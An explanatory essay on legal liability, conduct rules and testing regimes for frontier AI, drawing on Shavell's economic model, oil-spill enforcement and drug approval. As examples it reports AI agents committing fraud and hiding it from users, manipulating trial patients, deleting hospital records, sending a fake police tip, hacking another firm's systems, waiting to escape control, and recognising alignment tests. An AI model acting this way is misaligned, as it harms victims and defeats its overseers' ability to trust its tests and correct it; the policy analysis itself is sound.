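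American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people carry them out carefully. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example. Weil wants courts to treat developing frontier AI the same way. Training a frontier model is uncommon even though more than a billion people use AI, because only a few companies do it, just as many people drive through tunnels but few blast them. Legislators could also settle the question by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would declare frontier AI ultra-hazardous and make developers strictly liable for the catastrophic harm it causes.

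A narrower option is to make the developer liable only when the AI system behaves wrongfully. In an example from Weil, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails and steals people's identities, and hides this from the user. The user has done nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to identify any precaution that the developer should have taken. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for such cases. To hold the developer liable, the victims would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a legal wrong if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it.

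Fraud and many other wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and it is doubtful that an AI system knows or intends anything. SB 358 would let a court infer a mental state from an AI agent's behaviour if the court would infer it from the same behaviour in a human, unless the developer rebutted the inference.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School offer a more general solution in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that the law should either attribute intentions to AI agents, much as courts presume that people intend the foreseeable results of their acts, or hold the agents to objective standards such as reasonable care. The people and companies that design and use the agents would be responsible. Ayres and Balkin reason that nobody should come to owe a lighter duty of care by replacing a human worker with an AI agent.

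In the hospital's case, a court applying this idea could compare the maintenance tool with a human technician. A careful technician would have checked for a second copy before deleting patient records, and an employer would normally have to pay for the harm caused by a technician who did not. Similarly, a company could be liable for harm caused by a careless agent even if the company itself had been careful. The comparison works well when an agent takes over a human job, but it gives less guidance when the agent does something no human could, such as inspecting millions of transactions a minute, or makes a mistake no human would.

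### Charging for a catastrophe from a near miss

Even strict liability can't deter a harm so large that nobody could pay for it or no working court would be left to hear the claim. Weil therefore proposes that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages to the victims' compensation, in proportion to the risk of catastrophe.

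Weil imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The drug company did not want this. The case shows that the system will deceive and coerce people to achieve its goal, and a more capable system with the same tendency might have waited for an opportunity to do far worse.

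The arithmetic is simple. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe that would do harm *H*, and suppose that near misses are *k* times as likely, so that the chance of one is *kp*. If each near miss costs the developer punitive damages *D*, its expected payment equals the expected harm when

*kp* × *D* = *p* × *H*, which gives *D* = *H*/*k*

The developer can pay at most *M*, counting its assets and insurance, so the scheme can cover a catastrophe only if *H* is no larger than *kM*.

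Suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people, a harm of $10 trillion at $10 million a life, and the developer could pay at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, the right punitive award is $10 billion per near miss, which the developer can just afford. If there are only ten, the award would have to be $1 trillion, a hundred times what the developer could pay. Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that the proposal would probably fail when there are only ten near misses. Approval by a regulator might then be necessary as a backstop.

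Because *p* cancels out, a court would not need to know how likely the catastrophe was. But it would need *H* and *k*, and nobody has a record from which to estimate the ratio of near misses to a disaster that has never occurred. Liability was attractive largely because it required no agreement about such risks. Under Weil's proposal, judges and juries would have to settle, in each lawsuit, questions about risk that legislators could not. Weil recognises the problem and wants safety researchers to develop methods of estimating these risks.

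A second difficulty is that the most dangerous systems may give the fewest warnings. An AI system that understands its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. For such a system *k* is small, so the punitive damages would be the weakest deterrent for the most dangerous systems. Some near misses also hurt nobody, which leaves no one to sue.

The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If the patients in the drug trial received $20 million, a ratio of nine to one would allow punitive damages of $180 million, less than 2% of the $10 billion in the example. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Weil's proposal would charge developers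 for danger to such people, so courts would probably have to change their approach before it could work at full scale.

The proposal falls between the two methods of control. A developer pays only after some harm has occurred, but the amount depends on the risk it took.

### European and American law in late 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in adapting liability to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the directive should make compensation for defective AI software easier to obtain.

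Under the directive, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Other provisions address the problem of opaque models. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

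The directive still has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data not used for professional purposes. The hospital therefore could not claim under the directive for its deleted records, though a patient injured by the interruption might be able to. Liability is strict, meaning that a company can be liable even if it took care. But unless a member state chooses otherwise, the company has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

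A second directive would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people and businesses that sue for negligence under national law. It would have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did, once the claimant had proved the fault and met certain other conditions. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

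The European Parliament debated the withdrawal in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the AI Act consists mainly of conduct rules, and fining a company for breaking one does not compensate the people it harmed.

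The law on testing matters because product liability traditionally depends on a company having supplied a product. In an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan writes that product liability has limited scope in areas including the use of models inside the company, the storage of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and open-source release. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. If police had arrested someone because of that tip, that person could not have pointed to a defective product they had bought.

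The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate," according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But existing law may not make them liable. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent breaks into a system on its own. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the business that uses the agent.

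The administration has not relied on liability alone either. On 9 October its AI task force told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" or face unspecified consequences. This is in substance a conduct rule, because it requires companies to report every incident, whether or not anyone sues.

Two days earlier, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That would be strict liability, so outsiders would not have to find a fault in a model they can't inspect.

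Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents. It would expose developers and operators to civil and criminal liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so courts would still have to decide what limits are reasonable. An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, follows product law instead. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary lists defective design and failure to warn among the bill's grounds for suing a developer.

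The CLAIM Act is still a draft, but its prospects improved when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They take control in January 2027 and are preparing bills on company liability and on independent testing of advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

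## An economic model of when conduct rules beat liability

Conduct rules and liability can both make companies spend more on preventing harm. Economists who compare them ask which one produces the right precautions at the lowest total cost. Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) that the answer depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm it might do, how likely its victims are to sue, and how much each system costs to run.

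### What decides the choice

Someone cutting down a tree in a back garden can judge better than any official how likely it is to hit the neighbour's garage, and the prospect of paying for the damage is a good reason to be careful. But sometimes the state knows more. If officials know that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, the threat of a lawsuit will do little to change what the users do. Shavell suggests that the state might then ban the insecticide, unless officials can tell people about the danger.

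Ability to pay matters because nobody can lose more than they have, so liability gives people too little reason to avoid harms larger than their assets. This judgment-proof problem affects even rich companies if the harm is large enough. In 1967 the supertanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled its oil off Britain and France, causing more than $16 million in damage. According to *Optimal Enforcement Strategy to Prevent Oil Spills* (Cohen 1985), a US court limited the owners' liability to $50, the value of the one salvaged lifeboat. They eventually paid about $3 million because an international agreement applied. The limit here came from maritime law rather than the owners' finances, but it weakens a shipowner's reason to be careful in the same way.

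A company may also escape paying because nobody sues. Someone with lung cancer may never learn whether the cause was the workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Other harms take decades to appear, or are spread across so many people that no single victim would find a lawsuit worthwhile.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer, because courts act only after something goes wrong, whereas inspectors have to visit careful and careless companies alike. The economist Donald Wittman described this in 1977 as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. For a hotel, the inputs are precautions such as sprinklers, and the output is a fire.

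### Shavell's equations

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put knowledge, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit into a small mathematical model. A company spends *x* dollars on care. The chance of an accident is *p*(*x*), which falls as the company spends more, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does harm *h*, which differs between companies. Society wants the total of care and expected harm to be as small as possible:

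*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

A company under strict liability makes a different calculation. Its victims sue with probability *q*, and it can't pay more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) means whichever of the two is smaller. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, this is the same as society's total, and liability alone produces the right amount of care. Otherwise the company spends too little.

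A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring a certain level of care before a company may operate. But the regulator in the model knows only the average harm that companies might do, so the best available rule is a single standard that suits the average company. Under that standard, the safest companies have to spend too much on care, and the most dangerous ones may spend too little.

The state can also use both tools, requiring companies to meet the standard while keeping them liable for harm. Each company then spends what the standard requires, or more if liability would make it spend more. Because liability makes many of the more dangerous companies exceed the standard, the regulator can usually set it lower than it would without liability.

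### The $86.12 standard

In Shavell's numerical example, a company that spends *x* dollars on care has an accident with probability *p*(*x*) = e^(−0.1*x*), so each additional $10 cuts the chance by nearly two-thirds. The harm an accident would cause varies among companies from $10,000 to $100,000 in steps of $1,000, with each amount equally common.

Care is worth buying until one more dollar of it reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar:

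0.1 × e^(−0.1*x*) × *h* = 1, which gives *x* = 10 × ln(0.1*h*)

A company that could do $10,000 of harm should therefore spend $69.08, and one that could do $100,000 should spend $92.10. The average harm is $55,000, so the best single standard is 10 × ln(5,500), or $86.12.

Under liability, a company spends the amount given by the formula with *h* replaced by *q* × min(*h*, *y*). If every company has $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued after an accident, the most dangerous company spends $88.82, which is close to the ideal. If the figures are $60,000 and 50%, it spends only $80.06, and its chance of an accident is more than three times what it should be.

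The table shows the cost of care plus expected harm, averaged over all the companies and calculated from these assumptions. If every company took ideal care, the average would be $94.62.

| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | Standard alone | Both | Best standard when both apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.12 | $94.73 | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.12 | $96.04 | $76 |
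| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.12 | $96.12 | $86.12 |

Liability beats the standard when companies can pay most of the harm and victims usually sue, and the standard wins when neither is true. The middle case is practically a tie. (Shavell reports liability as the winner there too, but on his own assumptions it comes out five cents behind.)

In the first case, the best policy is technically to use both tools, with the standard lowered to $70. But that standard affects only companies that could do less than about $13,000 of harm, and adding it to liability improves the result by only about a tenth of a cent per company. In the last case, liability adds nothing to the standard, because no company would spend more than $86.12 for fear of a lawsuit. The amounts are specific to this example, but they show that using both tools can be the best policy and still be barely better than using one.

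Shavell also considers a case in which part of the harm is the same for every company, and only the regulator knows whether that part is $0, $10,000 or $20,000. If companies have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, the best standard to use alongside liability is $0, $70 or $81 respectively. A regulator who knows that the danger is greater than companies believe should therefore require more of them, and one who knows it is smaller should rely on liability alone.

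The equations leave out running costs, but the example allows a rough comparison. The average chance of an accident is about 0.03%, so if resolving each accident costs the legal system $200, liability costs about six cents per company. Inspecting every company would cost more than that per company, though random checks would cost less than universal ones.

All this assumes strict liability. Negligence can work better for a company that is only somewhat short of money, because a company that takes proper care owes no damages. Under negligence, the most dangerous company, with $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, would spend the full $92.10 on care, since being careless would cost it $98.82 in care and expected damages. With $60,000 and a 50% chance of suit, being careless would cost only $90.06, so the company would stay careless. *Deterring Oil Spills* (Cohen, 2010) suggests combining negligence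 with more government monitoring for spills large enough to bankrupt the company. Negligence requires the court to know what proper care is, which is far from settled for advanced AI.

### Fining the act instead of the harm

So far we have assumed that the regulator can make companies comply. In practice, the state usually fines companies that do not, and these fines are act-based sanctions. Obidzinski explains in *Act-Based Sanctions* (2016) that, in the simplest case, act-based sanctions and penalties for harm deter equally well. They are not equivalent when offenders have limited assets, dislike risk or can spend money on avoiding detection, or when punishment is costly.

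Shavell illustrates the effect of limited assets with an act that has a 10% chance of doing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, but the person who commits the act gains only 50, so society would be better off without it. If the law penalizes people only when harm occurs, the person has a 10% chance of losing, at most, everything they own. This deters them only if they own at least 500, because 10% of 500 is 50. If the law instead imposes a fine of 100 every time someone commits the act, it deters anyone who owns at least 50.

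In general, a penalty for harm deters someone who gains *b* from an act only if their assets are at least *b*/*p*, where *p* is the chance that the act causes harm. If a penalty for the act itself is certain to be imposed, assets of *b* are enough, so the advantage of fining the act grows as harm becomes less likely.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that releasing an AI model without a safeguard has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and would gain the developer $0.5 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, twice the gain, so the developer should not release the model that way.

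| Penalty | Calculation | Assets needed for it to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Damages after the catastrophe | $0.5 billion ÷ 0.001 | $500 billion |
| Fine for the release, if detection is certain | $0.5 billion ÷ 1 | $0.5 billion |
| Fine for the release, if the state detects one in ten | $0.5 billion ÷ 0.1 | $5 billion |

The largest technology companies are worth more than $500 billion on paper, but much of that value might disappear in the catastrophe that made them liable. Almost any frontier developer could pay a fine of $1 billion. If detection is poor, the fine for the act has to be ten times as large to make up for the releases that the state misses, but the developer still needs only a hundredth of the assets that liability for the harm would require.

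The weakness of the act-based penalty is that somebody has to know about the 0.1%. If the true chance were 0.01%, the expected harm would be only $0.1 billion, and a $1 billion fine would stop a release that did more good than harm. Damages don't require officials to estimate the chance in advance. (A fine for the act would also fall mostly on companies that never hurt anyone, which raises a separate question of fairness.)

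### Inspections and fines for oil spills

Oil shipping resembles the model fairly closely. Spills depend partly on luck, some spillers are never identified, and the law limits what shipowners pay. The US Coast Guard also uses both tools, checking precautions and fining those who spill.

Cohen analysed 6,642 spills from tankers and barges between 1973 and 1977. The Coast Guard inspected vessels for compliance with its prevention rules, watched crews transfer oil in port, and patrolled harbours looking for slicks. Cohen compared the size of spills with the hours per transfer that Coast Guard districts spent on each activity, allowing for vessel size and the price of oil. Doubling the time spent watching transfers was associated with spills about 11% smaller, and doubling patrol time with spills about 13% smaller. Compliance inspections made no detectable difference to spill size, though Cohen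 notes that they could still have prevented some spills.

He also compared what spillers paid with what would have given them the right incentive. He put the damage at $3.75 for each gallon left in the water and the chance of identifying the spiller at about 60%. Dividing the first by the second gives $6.25 a gallon as the most a spiller should pay. The amounts are in 1981 dollars:

| Size of spill | Estimated fine and clean-up costs | Most the spiller should have paid |
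|---|---|---|
| 50 gallons | $1,563 | $313 |
| 1,000 gallons | $6,505 | $6,250 |
| 100,000 gallons | $100,321 | $625,000 |

The law was thus harsh on small spills and lenient on the large ones that did the most damage, partly because it capped the fine at $5,000.

Viladrich-Grau and Groves (1997), in *The Oil Spill Process*, found that Coast Guard monitoring reduced the number of spills and, to a lesser extent, their size. The fine a shipowner could expect had no effect on either. This seems to favour monitoring conduct over penalising harm, but the fines were very low, and larger ones may work. In a later study described in Cohen's *Oil Spills*, Weber and Crew estimated that raising the fine for large spills from $1 to $2 a gallon cut spillage by half.

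The Coast Guard's activities also mix conduct rules with penalties for harm. Crews probably take more care when an officer is watching, which is the aim of a conduct rule. But the officer will also see any spill, which makes a penalty for harm more likely. Patrols look for oil already in the water, so they work almost entirely through this second effect. The early results are therefore evidence for the value of detection at least as much as for the value of conduct rules.

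Inspections also did poorly in later data. Gawande and Bohara (2005), in *Agency Problems in Law Enforcement*, followed American tank ships and barges from 1990 to 1998, with 1,711 yearly records for ships and nearly 37,000 for barges. The hours inspectors spent on a vessel had no clear effect on how much it spilled, but the violations they found predicted spills well. Tank ships with twice as many violations spilled roughly 27% more oil and had about 80% more spills.

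So the inspectors were finding real problems, but that was apparently not enough. The Coast Guard usually imposed no fine for a first violation and expected the owner to fix it before the next inspection. Gawande and Bohara recommend light fines for repeated violations, and heavier ones if those fail. In their model, where the law caps liability, fines for spills can deter harm up to the cap, and fines for violations are needed to deter anything larger.

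That proposal is sensible, but the data can't confirm it, because the Coast Guard imposed almost no fines for violations, so there were too few to study. Inspections may also have been useful overall even though the data show no effect from inspection hours. If the Coast Guard already stopped inspecting when another hour was not worth its cost, extra hours might show little benefit.

After the *Exxon Valdez* disaster of 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. According to Cohen, the number of spills in US waters then fell from about 700 to 400 a year, and the volume from about 5 million gallons to 600,000. The Act raised penalties, required companies to have plans for preventing spills, and phased in double hulls. Because the Act combined these measures, the fall is good evidence for the package but not for any one part of it.

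### Applying the theory to frontier AI

Frontier developers know more than anyone else about their own models, which favours liability. But companies in Shavell's basic model know exactly how much harm they could do, and AI developers don't. If they underestimate it, they will take even less care under liability than the equations predict. The state may also know more than developers about certain dangers, such as how a foreign intelligence service would try to steal a model. And because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator could study each one instead of writing one rule for the average company.

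A large developer could easily compensate a hospital for deleted records, but no developer could pay for a catastrophe. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that the judgment-proof problem applies best to small firms, while governments often regulate large corporations with plenty of money and insurance. This is a fair objection to using the problem to explain most existing regulation, but it is much weaker for AI catastrophes, where the harm could far exceed even a giant company's resources.

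In the numerical example, a company that expects to pay half of the harm accepts twice the ideal chance of an accident, and one that expects to pay 1% accepts a hundred times the ideal chance. A developer with $10 billion that could cause $1 trillion of harm can pay only 1% of it. Compulsory insurance would help a little, and insurers might inspect developers as they do shipowners. But Cohen suggested basing a ship's insurance on the average cost of losing its whole cargo, and nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for an AI model.

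The chance of a lawsuit also varies. The hospital knows which tool deleted its records. Someone whose identity an AI agent has stolen may never find out who built the agent. After a catastrophe, many people would want to sue, but the developer would have run out of money by then.

Administrative costs favour conduct rules more for frontier developers than for most industries. Even if each test is expensive, supervising five or ten developers is cheap compared with supervising the thousands of firms that build products on their models. For those firms, liability has its usual advantage of costing little until something goes wrong.

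The theory therefore supports liability for the ordinary harms of AI and conduct rules for the catastrophic ones, even when the same model could cause both. A rule for catastrophes would also have to target the most dangerous companies. In the numerical example, the $70 standard affects only the safest companies and does nothing about the largest source of harm, the companies whose accidents would cost more than they own. Laws that apply only to frontier developers are an attempt to avoid this problem.

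### Politics, races and irreversible harm

In Shavell's model, companies choose how careful to be but not whether to operate. The model therefore leaves out that strict liability or a licence can affect whether a developer releases an AI model, while a required minimum level of care may not.

Shavell's model also unrealistically assumes a regulator free from politics, though he acknowledges that interest groups influence real choices between regulation and liability. Officials can weaken a rule even after it becomes law. The statute required a fine of $5,000 for each spill, but the Coast Guard's average fine in Cohen's data was $510. Cohen cites evidence that officers saw fining people as inconsistent with their other work, protecting life and property. A few wealthy AI companies would be well placed to lobby for a weak standard, or for one so expensive to meet that it keeps out competitors.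 Lobbying can weaken liability too, since an industry can seek a cap on damages like the one shipowners have long had.

Courts in the model never make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer examine what happens when they do, using the example of a nuclear plant. A company with a safe design might decide not to build because a court could wrongly find it negligent after an accident. Society loses out if the plant would have brought benefits, such as cleaner air, that the company could not charge for. A regulator who certifies the design in advance can reduce the risk of a wrongful negligence finding, so a conduct rule may encourage a useful activity. Regulators also make mistakes, and the argument works only if regulators can often tell safe designs from unsafe ones.

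Competition between developers also reduces care. Suppose each dollar a developer spends on care also delays its product enough to lose a dollar of profit to a rival. The rival gains that profit, so the care still costs society only one dollar, but it costs the developer two. The developer would therefore take too little care even if it had unlimited assets and were certain to be sued. In the numerical example, it would spend $6.93 less than it should, and its chance of an accident would double. A conduct rule that applied to all the rivals would remove much of this pressure, but no country can impose one on developers everywhere.

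Finally, the equations treat a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. This is reasonable for damaged garages, which are common enough that the losses average out. It is much less reasonable for a catastrophe that might happen only once, which a legislator could sensibly spend more than the expected harm to avoid. Liability also depends on accidents to show companies and courts which precautions were missing. This has worked for hotels and tankers, but it can't work for a disaster from which society does not recover.

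## Rules that require testing, delay or approval

A testing rule requires a developer to learn something about a model before taking the next step with it. The rule is a gate if someone can stop that step when the result is bad. Preventing a catastrophe this way is clearly better than suing afterwards, because no developer could pay for the damage. But a gate is useful only if the people running it can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

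### What a testing rule has to specify

Legislators have to decide which models the rule covers, who tests them, what the testers measure, what result counts as failure and what happens next.

A common trigger for these rules is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on two California bills, reports that one of them, AB 1, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performed 400 trillion useful operations a second would need almost 800 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about a month. Developers know how much compute they will use before training starts, so they also know whether the rule will apply. But a newer model may be more dangerous than an older one that took more compute to train.

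A trigger based on measured ability would match the danger more closely. But nobody knows a model's abilities before testing it, so the law would need an inexpensive preliminary test for a much larger group of models.

Company size is a third possibility. The strictest duties in AB 1 would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to *ASSURE Act* (2026), a summary by the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced the bill. This would spare start-ups, but a cheap model built for virology could be more dangerous than an expensive one built for office work.

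Any fixed number will also go out of date. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a federal law must let an agency change which models and developers it covers, because Congress can take years to amend a law even when everyone agrees. Committee amendments to California's vetoed SB 1047, as described by the California Assembly, would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027. The drawback is that officials with this power can narrow the law as easily as they can widen it.

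Testers might measure what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist a determined user, or how it behaves when unsupervised. The model behind the hospital's maintenance tool might be useless for designing weapons and still delete the patient records, so a developer that tested only what the model can do would miss the problem.

A pass mark is easy to set for deleted files but hard to set for catastrophes, because no test produces a result such as "a 1% chance of 50 deaths". Testers can measure whether the model helps novices do better at a harmless laboratory task, but someone then has to judge what that implies about weapons. Even 10,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.03%.

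A regulator need not ban a model that fails a test. It could let the developer release the model without the power to delete files, release it to a few customers first, or repair and retest it before release. But repeated testing gives a dangerous model more chances to pass by luck. If such a model has a 20% chance of passing each time and the developer changes nothing important, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A sensible rule would therefore make the developer report every attempt.

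A required check also has to come at the right stage. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI. The suit alleges that OpenAI did not properly secure and monitor models during testing and that its AI agents hacked Hugging Face's systems as a result. If this is true, a check at public release would have come too late. AB 1 would require developers to assess the risk of a catastrophe before they use a model internally, and again before release.

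### Who tests and who can refuse

The four main arrangements differ in who does the testing and in what happens if officials do nothing:

| Arrangement | Who runs the tests | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-testing | The developer | The release goes ahead |
| Outside testing | An independent firm or a public body | The release goes ahead, unless the law requires a pass |
| Government power to block | Any of these | The release goes ahead |
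| Licensing | Usually the developer, with an agency judging the results | The model stays off the market |

American drug law has used both a power to block sales and a licence requirement. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objected. In 1962 Congress made the company wait for approval and prove that the drug worked. The difference matters most when the evidence is thin, because a company that needs a licence can't sell until it has resolved the doubt, whereas under a power to block it can sell unless the regulator objects.

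Self-testing costs little, and the developer knows its own model best, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. In September 2026, a coalition of 20 organisations asked the Senate, in a letter published by ARI (2026), to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. The coalition argues that the AI companies' recent promises of openness "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

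An outside tester may not be independent if the company being tested chooses and pays it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most, and measuring smoke is easier than evaluating an AI model. Still, the results are a good reason to care who pays AI evaluators. Under AB 1, the state would assign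 evaluators to work inside the large developers.

Different dangers also require different testers. In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards, and government and private testers would test models continuously. An aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that a test for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while a private tester might know more about AI agents that deceive their operators. The framework leaves penalties to be decided later.

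### Passing a dangerous model or holding back a safe one

Whoever decides whether an AI model can be released can err by allowing a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one that would have done some good. A stricter test makes the first error less likely but the second more likely, so reducing both requires a more accurate test.

Suppose that a model has a probability *p* of being dangerous, that releasing a dangerous model costs *L*, and that holding back a safe one costs *D*. Holding the model back is the better choice when

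*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which gives *p* > *D*/(*D* + *L*)

If an unnecessary delay would cost $2 billion and a dangerous release would cost $98 billion, the rule should stop any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous release would cost $1 trillion instead, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models but also fails 10% of the safe ones. It stops 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. Of the 865 that pass, 10 are dangerous, or 1.2%, which is below the 2% threshold. Requiring this test is therefore worthwhile at the $98 billion figure, even though most of the models it stops are harmless and critics could truthfully cite many of them.

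Requiring approval for new drugs can prevent harm, but it can also keep useful drugs off the market. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey of the FDA kept asking for better evidence of its safety until doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in America. The case helped to bring about the 1962 drug law. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year fell by more than half after the law. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Some of the fall probably had other causes, since the number was already declining before 1962.

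In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, using data on how much damage each disease does. The usual statistical standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. They calculated that the best standard would allow a chance of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By the same reasoning, a regulator should tolerate more doubt about an AI model that might give bad tax advice than about one that might help to start an epidemic.

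More staff can also reduce delay without lowering the standard. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, in exchange for review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety caused the loss of at most about 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn, though FDA staff disputed this result. An AI agency with a short deadline and few testers could also end up rushing its reviews.

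The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug stays the same after approval, whereas developers update models and customers give them new tools. Drug regulators can count deaths from a disease, but nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe, so *L* and *p* are both guesses. Political pressure may differ too. Drug regulators are cautious because the victims of a bad drug are easy to find, while people who die waiting for a good one seldom know it. A rich AI company would complain loudly about a delayed model, which might make its regulator too lenient.

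Wrongly delaying a model is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing one. A developer can release a delayed model next month, with some loss of profit and benefit, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

### When the test itself misleads

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The pollution controls worked properly during the test but much less well on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and all of them had passed their official tests. Researchers, including a team at West Virginia University, exposed the fraud by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads.

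A developer could deliberately cheat on an AI test, and criminal penalties for false results would help deter that. A developer could also, without intending to deceive anyone, keep correcting the problems found in testing until the model does well on the test but has improved little elsewhere.

A model may also recognise a test even if no engineer intended it to. Alignment evaluations test whether a model does what its developers intend when it could do otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that the model considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

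Even with the 96% figure, the test result would be misleading only if the model behaved better when it suspected a test and was less suspicious in real use. The suspicion may not change its behaviour, or may be just as common during ordinary work, and in either case the test could still be a fair guide. But the testers can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will continue afterwards.

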